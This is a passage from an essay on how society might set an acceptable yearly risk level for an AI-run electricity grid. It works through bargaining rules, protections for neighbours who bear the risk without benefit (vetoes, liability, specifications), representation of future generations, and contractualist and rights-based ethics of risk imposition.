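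Companies don't seem to have filled the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives developers credit for consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators when they define how much risk they will tolerate. It found no evidence of either for at least one developer, and no numerical tolerance. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have been able to use the language of safety engineering for thresholds nobody can verify because there is no risk tolerance that society accepts. I don't know of any survey that asked a representative sample for a tolerated probability of harm from AI, so a regulator who wanted to base ε on public opinion would have to commission one.

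The wording of the question would matter a great deal. A risk of one in 10,000 a year is also a risk of about one in 125 over an eighty-year life, and I expect many people would accept the risk when stated the first way and refuse it when stated the second. The question would also have to include what people get in return. If the bill savings on the grid doubled, the customers' preferred level would rise from 0.25 to 1 per cent, even though their fear of accidents would be unchanged.

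### Can people judge small probabilities?

The usual objection to letting the public set risk limits is that people estimate risks poorly. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues, participants estimated how often various causes kill Americans. They overestimated deaths from rare, dramatic causes such as tornadoes and botulism, and underestimated deaths from common ones such as strokes and diabetes. An assembly that made the same mistakes would set strict limits on the wrong dangers.

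The standard reply is that experts estimate how likely an accident is, and the public decides what likelihood is acceptable. People can have a view on how much danger their family should face without knowing how often power lines fall.

I find this mostly convincing, but assembly members still need some sense of what the number means to choose a limit. If they can't tell one in 10,000 from one in 100,000, their median is largely noise. Comparisons with other risks help. The American nuclear commissioners expressed their goal as a fraction of the risk from all other accidents, and an assembly could likewise choose a multiple of the risk people already face from the human-run grid. If that risk is 0.25 per cent a year, members who want the AI to be twice as safe have chosen a limit of 0.125 per cent without having to judge small probabilities.

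The division of work also requires the public to believe the experts. Customers who think accidents are twice as likely as the certificate states would vote for a certified level of 0.06 per cent instead of 0.25. Neither a ballot paper nor the solver's input would show whether they chose that number because of their beliefs or their values. An assembly has an advantage over both a solver and a referendum because its members can question the engineers before they vote, and the organisers can ask members separately how likely they think accidents are and how much risk they would accept.

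## Protecting people who are not at the table

A solver counts only the stakeholders, and so far the grid's operator and customers have bargained without their neighbours. Suppose a plan brings the neighbours no benefit, since they buy their electricity elsewhere, but causes them expected harm of £4x million a year, where x is still ε divided by 1 per cent. An accident would then do £400 million of damage to the neighbours, on top of the £600 million to customers.

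The Nash rule still gives 0.44 per cent, because the product it maximises does not include the neighbours' loss. At that level, the plan is Pareto-optimal for the two parties who bargained over it, and both come out ahead, but part of the cost falls on the neighbours, who lose an average of £1.78 million a year.

Counting the neighbours doesn't necessarily lower ε. With s = √x, the gains and losses of all three groups add up to 16s − 10s², which peaks at s = 0.8, or a risk of 0.64 per cent. The neighbours would lose £2.56 million at that level, which is above the Nash level. Judged by the total, the two-party bargain therefore takes slightly too little risk. It is mainly objectionable because it is unfair, since the neighbours bear losses while others receive all the gains. If the solver used the maximum-sum rule, leaving the neighbours out would also make the risk too high, at 1 per cent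 instead of 0.64.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. The country gains more from the factory than it loses, but the people who live nearby bear the whole health risk and get a much smaller share of the money. A standard risk-benefit analysis adds up all the gains and losses regardless of how they are distributed.

The neighbours could get a veto, with or without the right to sell it, or the law could make the operator pay for the harm it does them. The table compares these protections, under the Nash rule, with the two-party bargain and with the largest total.

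| Arrangement | ε per year | Operator | Customers | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.44% | £6.67m | £1.33m | −£1.78m |
| Veto, no payments | 0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Veto the neighbours can sell | 0.48% | £2.50m | £1.28m | £2.50m |
| Operator fully liable to neighbours | 0.39% | £4.69m | £1.41m | £0 |
| Largest total for all three | 0.64% | £8.00m | £0.96m | −£2.56m |

### Vetoes and hold-outs

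If the operator can't pay the neighbours, they lose from every plan with an ε above zero, so they veto all such plans. These vetoes cost the operator and customers a combined £8 million and save the neighbours £1.78 million.

A seat in the bargaining lets the neighbours stop everything under three of the four rules, all but the maximum-sum rule. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules never leave a party below its fallback. Leximin also picks zero, because the neighbours always have the smallest gain.

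A veto does less damage when the fallback is also dangerous. Suppose the human-run grid already exposes customers and neighbours to a 0.25 per cent yearly risk of the same accident. The neighbours then gain from any plan with a lower risk. The Nash level is about 0.10 per cent with the neighbours at the table, compared with 0.60 per cent when only the operator and customers bargained. Everyone gets a safer grid than today's, and the operator still makes some savings.

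Payment makes a deal possible even when the fallback is safe. The operator gains £6.67 million from the 0.44 per cent plan, so it could pay the neighbours £1.78 million and keep £4.89 million. If the neighbours bargain over the price, they get more than that. For a payment of t, the Nash rule maximises

(10s − t) × (6s − 6s²) × (t − 4s²).

Whatever the level of risk, the best t splits the operator's savings, minus the neighbours' harm, evenly between them. Each ends up with £2.5 million, and ε rises slightly to 0.48 per cent because the neighbours now share in the profit from running the lines harder. This assumes that offering money doesn't itself turn people against the plan, as it did in the Swiss survey on nuclear waste.

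Dividing the neighbours into more groups, each with a veto it can sell, strengthens this effect and makes the grid more dangerous. With nine groups sharing the harm equally, the Nash level rises to 0.73 per cent. The operator and each group get about £560,000, while the customers' gain falls to £750,000.

In real negotiations, unlike in a solver, separate vetoes also encourage people to hold out. Imagine 2,000 neighbouring households, each with an expected loss of £889 a year at the 0.44 per cent level. If 1,999 of them have accepted that sum, the last can block the deal and so demand almost all of the operator's remaining £4.89 million, which gives every household a reason to sign last. Even if no household holds out for more money, but each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing any price on principle, the chance that all 2,000 agree is only about 14 per cent.

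Philosophers raise the same problem about requiring actual consent to every risk. Under that rule, you could forbid others to drive in your town, and they could forbid you to heat your house with coal. Hansson describes the result as a society of stalemates. Giving the neighbours one shared veto, exercised by majority vote, would prevent most hold-outs, but the majority could then sell the safety of the few households closest to the lines.

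### Liability when the operator can't pay

Liability lets the plan go ahead without the neighbours' agreement but makes the operator pay if the plan harms them. The operator's gain becomes 10s − 4s², and the Nash rule picks s = 5/8, which gives a risk of 0.39 per cent. This is only slightly below 0.44 because running the lines harder still saves the operator far more than it adds to the expected damages. The neighbours break even on average, so full liability does more to correct the unfairness than to reduce the danger.

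This works only if the operator can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses cases where someone could cause more damage than their assets cover. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they lose everything either way. They may therefore take up activities that are too dangerous and take too little care over them. One of Shavell's examples is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

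If the grid operator has only £100 million, it will act as if an accident would cost the neighbours £100 million instead of £400 million. The Nash level rises to 0.43 per cent, almost what it was without liability. The neighbours can recover a quarter of their losses, which leaves them with an expected loss of £1.3 million a year.

An operator with limited assets has a stronger reason to be careful under a negligence rule, where it pays only if it failed to take proper care, than under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes. Suppose better monitoring costs £600,000 a year and halves the risk of an accident from 0.44 to 0.22 per cent. The monitoring is worth buying because it saves the neighbours £880,000 in expected harm. Under strict liability, an operator with £200 million would not buy it, because its expected payments would fall by only £440,000. Under negligence, the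 operator would buy it, because doing so would free it from £880,000 of expected liability. But the neighbours would then get nothing if an accident happened anyway.

Insurance could cover the gap, but operators with the largest gap have the least reason to buy it. If an operator with £100 million bought cover for the full £400 million, three-quarters of the premium would go towards losses it would never have had to pay. The law can require insurance or a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such rules can improve decisions about risk but may also shut out some firms with little money. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful when insurers can't.

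A certificate could help with this by giving the insurer a figure to base the premium on. The insurer would still have to judge the world model and check that the operator kept the lines in the condition the proof assumes. The operator could easily afford full cover on the grid, which at 0.39 per cent would cost about £1.6 million a year before the insurer's own costs.

*A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) shows that if people are risk-averse, some who couldn't pay in full for the harm they cause spend more on care than some who could. A small operator that fears bankruptcy might therefore be more careful than Shavell's result for strict liability suggests, but it still couldn't fully compensate its victims after an accident.

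Victims must also show who harmed them. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which gives five extra people per thousand exposed a fatal disease. The first causes a cancer that almost nobody otherwise gets, so the victims are easy to identify. The second raises leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, so investigators can detect the harm but can't tell which five patients the chemical made ill. The third raises lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, an increase that looks like chance. A liability system could compensate the first group and might share money among the second, but the third would never have a case. An AI plan that slightly worsened air pollution would probably cause the third kind of harm.

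### Payments and the risk of death

Even a solvent operator may find it hard to work out the right payment. Each household's expected loss of £889 comes from the chance of an accident that would cost it £200,000. If the household owns £300,000 and has logarithmic utility, it would need about £1,450 a year in advance to be as well off as before. The operator could still afford this for all 2,000 households, but a court or solver that set the payment at the expected loss would leave them worse off.

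If an accident might kill a neighbour, payment afterwards can reach only the survivors. Payment in advance at least goes to the person who bears the risk, and people do accept extra pay for dangerous work. But a neighbour without a veto can't refuse the risk the way a worker can refuse a dangerous job.

The price also depends on how many people share the risk. A plan that gives each of 2,000 people a one-in-100,000 chance of dying has the same expected number of deaths as one that gives a single person a one-in-50 chance. Most of the 2,000 might accept a modest sum, while the one person might refuse any amount. A solver that assigned a fixed price to each expected death would treat the two plans as equivalent.

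### Writing the protection into the specification

Dalrymple's example specification bounds the harm to anyone who would have been safe had the AI done nothing. Under it, the neighbours wouldn't need to bargain or sue, because it counts a neighbour as much as a customer. The bound must hold before the plan runs, so the neighbours' protection doesn't depend on whether the operator has the assets to pay damages.

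It also means that one person's gain cannot excuse another's loss. Suppose a northern household faces a 10-in-10,000 chance of injury under the present grid, and a new plan removes this danger but gives a southern household a 2-in-10,000 chance. Injuries become less likely overall, but the specification still counts the southern risk in full, because that household would have been safe without the AI.

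A rule that limits the yearly chance of injuring "someone" to one in 10,000 can refer to each person or to anyone at all. If it refers to each person, it would allow 100 expected injuries a year among a million customers. If it refers to anyone at all, the chance of even one injury must stay within that limit, but the plan may put all of the risk on the same household.

Hansson's example of a gas leak in a chemical factory shows how much the two readings can differ. A repairman can fix the leak, but with a 90 per cent chance of dying. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 people nearby a one-in-1,000 chance of death.

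| | Repairman goes in | Factory releases the gas |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk to any one person | 90% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths | 0.9 | 10 |
| Chance that anyone dies, if the deaths are independent | 90% | over 99.99% |

A limit on each person's risk favours releasing the gas, while a limit on the total risk favours sending in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker may refuse to send him, even though more people will probably die, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights. A specification could include both limits, but in this case no reasonable pair would allow either option, and someone would have to choose which limit to break.

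Small risks from many plans also add up. If 100 AI systems each expose a household to a fatal risk of one in 100,000 a year, the household's total risk is about one in 1,000 a year, or nearly 8 per cent over eighty years. Every system meets its own limit, but the total is ten times the yearly limit that British regulators set for members of the public. Dalrymple planned a separate gatekeeper for each application, so none of them would necessarily detect the combined risk. He also wanted models from different fields to work together, so that a model of an epidemic could change the expected demand for electricity, for example. That might let a public body calculate each person's total exposure. It would then have to decide which operators could use a household's risk allowance, and they would probably bargain over that too.

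Nobody could easily check afterwards whether small risks had stayed within their limits. As a rule of thumb, Hansson says, studies of human populations can reliably detect an increase of about a tenth or more in the rate of a disease. The lifetime risk of a common fatal disease is about 10 per cent, so an added risk of one in 100 may go undetected. Most proposals for the level at which a fatal risk starts to matter are far lower, between one in 100,000 and one in a million. For these harms, the neighbours have to rely on the world model behind the certificate, because later health records won't reveal its mistakes.

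The specification also protects people only from the harms its writers included. They must define "injured" in formal terms, and may not think of lost sleep or falling house prices unless a neighbour tells them. Dalrymple acknowledges a substantial risk that affected people won't have enough say in what a specification contains, and added social oversight to his programme partly for this reason. He also wanted the programme's specifications to focus on harm from within the system. The bound might therefore not cover a neighbour hurt because a hacker took over the grid.

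### Who gets a seat

Kolly and Segerie leave open whether the stakeholders would be countries, companies or people not yet born. They hope that most stakeholders would put humanity's survival first, but are unsure whether this makes the approach robust.

Grouping neighbours with customers can hide the neighbours' losses again. Suppose one delegate speaks for all households in the region and adds up their interests. The delegate's gain is 6s − 10s², and the Nash bargain with the operator gives 0.16 per cent. The households gain £800,000 overall, but the neighbours still lose £640,000 while the customers gain £1.44 million. The grid is much safer than in the original bargain, yet the neighbours' position depends on whether the delegate shares the proceeds. A national government representing a whole population would face the same problem on a larger scale.

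Giving everyone at risk a seat isn't practical either, because a driver who passes under the lines twice a year would have a veto. It seems more sensible to reserve seats for groups that bear a substantial share of the danger and to protect everyone else through the specification and liability. The developer shouldn't decide what counts as substantial, since it may save money by excluding a group. In a 2024 call, Dalrymple addressed a related problem, asking for ways to make organisations that develop these systems take the risks and benefits to outsiders seriously when deciding what to release.

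Someone has to speak for people not yet born. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies, reviews how they consider the long term and makes recommendations, but has no veto. In the best-known test, the commissioner opposed the M4 relief road, a planned motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government dropped it in 2019. The First Minister cited both cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much difference the commissioner made.

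In Japanese laboratory studies, groups were more likely to leave resources for later participants when one member was assigned to speak for future people. This suggests that such a proxy can change a discussion, but the stakes were small and nobody's business depended on the result. A proxy's position can also be fragile. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse within a few years.

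A proxy in a solver would have more power than the Welsh commissioner, because the Nash rule gives each party a veto. It would also need to supply numbers that nobody could check with the people it represents. Its influence would depend heavily on the discount rate, which reduces the weight of later losses. At 3 per cent a year, £400 million of damage in fifty years counts as £91 million today. Whoever sets that rate could remove most of future people's influence without removing their proxy. A limit on the probability of harm in each future year would avoid discounting, although the world model would be less reliable for distant years.

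### When it is fair to impose a risk

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes first identifying who bears a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it. These roles can overlap. The analyst looks for troubling combinations of roles, then considers each person's own balance of risks and benefits and how these are distributed across the group. The customers have all three roles. The operator benefits and decides but faces little physical danger. The neighbours bear risk without benefiting or deciding, and the analyst can see this problem with the two-party bargain before anyone calculates ε.

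One response is that boundaries are rights and cannot be traded, so the operator may not endanger the neighbours without their consent, however much others gain. A veto that the neighbours can sell is compatible with this view if they may sell their own safety, but liability is not, because the operator can endanger them first and compensate them later.

The usual reply is that a right against all risk would forbid almost everything, since even careful driving slightly raises the chance of killing someone. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of violating someone's rights must be before imposing that risk no longer violates their rights. He thought a numerical threshold would be hard to reconcile with a tradition in which stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Hansson concludes that any such threshold must come from outside the theory of rights, so a regulator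 can't derive ε from a belief in strong boundaries alone.

A theory based only on probabilities also has gaps. Hansson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk compares throwing a brick at someone from a high building with throwing one without checking who is below. The two acts differ morally in a way that probability doesn't obviously capture. Similarly, a grid plan that deliberately cuts off a hospital to keep other districts supplied may have the same ε as one whose lines occasionally fall.

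Hansson proposes that people have a right not to face risks from other people's actions, but that other considerations can override this right. Someone may expose you to a risk if this is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to your advantage. For example, drivers accept the danger from each other's cars. The exchange can also involve different kinds of risks and benefits.

Suppose the neighbours buy their power from a second, identical grid, whose lines run past the first grid's customers. Each household then benefits from one grid and faces danger from both. If the operator and customers of each grid bargain separately, both grids run at 0.44 per cent. Every party gains from its own bargain, but the households of each region gain £1.33 million from their own grid and lose £1.78 million because of the other, leaving them about £440,000 a year worse off than with neither plan.

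Reciprocity therefore isn't enough, because the exchange must also leave people better off. For these households, that requires an ε below 0.36 per cent on both grids. If all the operators and households bargained together over a common level, the Nash rule would give 0.16 per cent. Hansson's condition can produce a limit on risk, which depends on how much people value cheaper power. The original neighbours get nothing in exchange for the danger, so even a very small ε fails the condition unless the operator pays them or they benefit in some other way.

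Contractualists, following T. M. Scanlon, ask whether any individual could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. They compare one person's objection with another's and don't add up small benefits to many people. In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), Johann Frick applies this approach to the prospects each person has before anyone knows who will suffer. At 0.44 per cent, a neighbouring household expects to lose £889 a year, while a typical customer gains about £1.33 if there are a million customers, so the neighbour's objection to the plan is far stronger than any one customer's objection to giving it up.

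The operator's owners complicate this comparison. If one person owned the company, that person would lose £6.67 million without the plan, which looks like a much stronger objection than the neighbour's. Contractualists would have to ask how the money would affect each person's life instead of comparing amounts, and a solver given only monetary gains couldn't make that judgement.

Contractualists also disagree about when to compare objections. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) sets out the dilemma. If people can object on the basis of what actually happens, the victims of rare accidents could rule out most public policies. If only expected outcomes count, contractualism may recommend the same things as cost-benefit analysis. In the grid case, contractualism and cost-benefit analysis still differ clearly, because the neighbours' prospects get worse while the total improves.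 They would be harder to tell apart if everyone shared the risks and savings equally.

Comparing individual prospects tends to favour the people at highest risk, even when helping others would prevent more harm. Suppose a safety budget could remove a yearly injury risk of one in 100 from each of 20 households, or one in a million from each of a million customers. The first option would prevent 0.2 expected injuries a year and the second would prevent one. A contractualist who compares individual prospects would help the 20 households. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) finds that this approach fits common intuitions in many such cases, but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

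*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that a contractualism based only on people's prospects before an accident also fails to establish that victims should get compensation. If a plan was acceptable to everyone beforehand, a household whose home later burned down had no decisive objection to it, so it is hard to explain under this theory why that household should now get more help than its neighbours. Someone who used the theory to approve a grid plan would therefore need a separate argument for making the operator liable.
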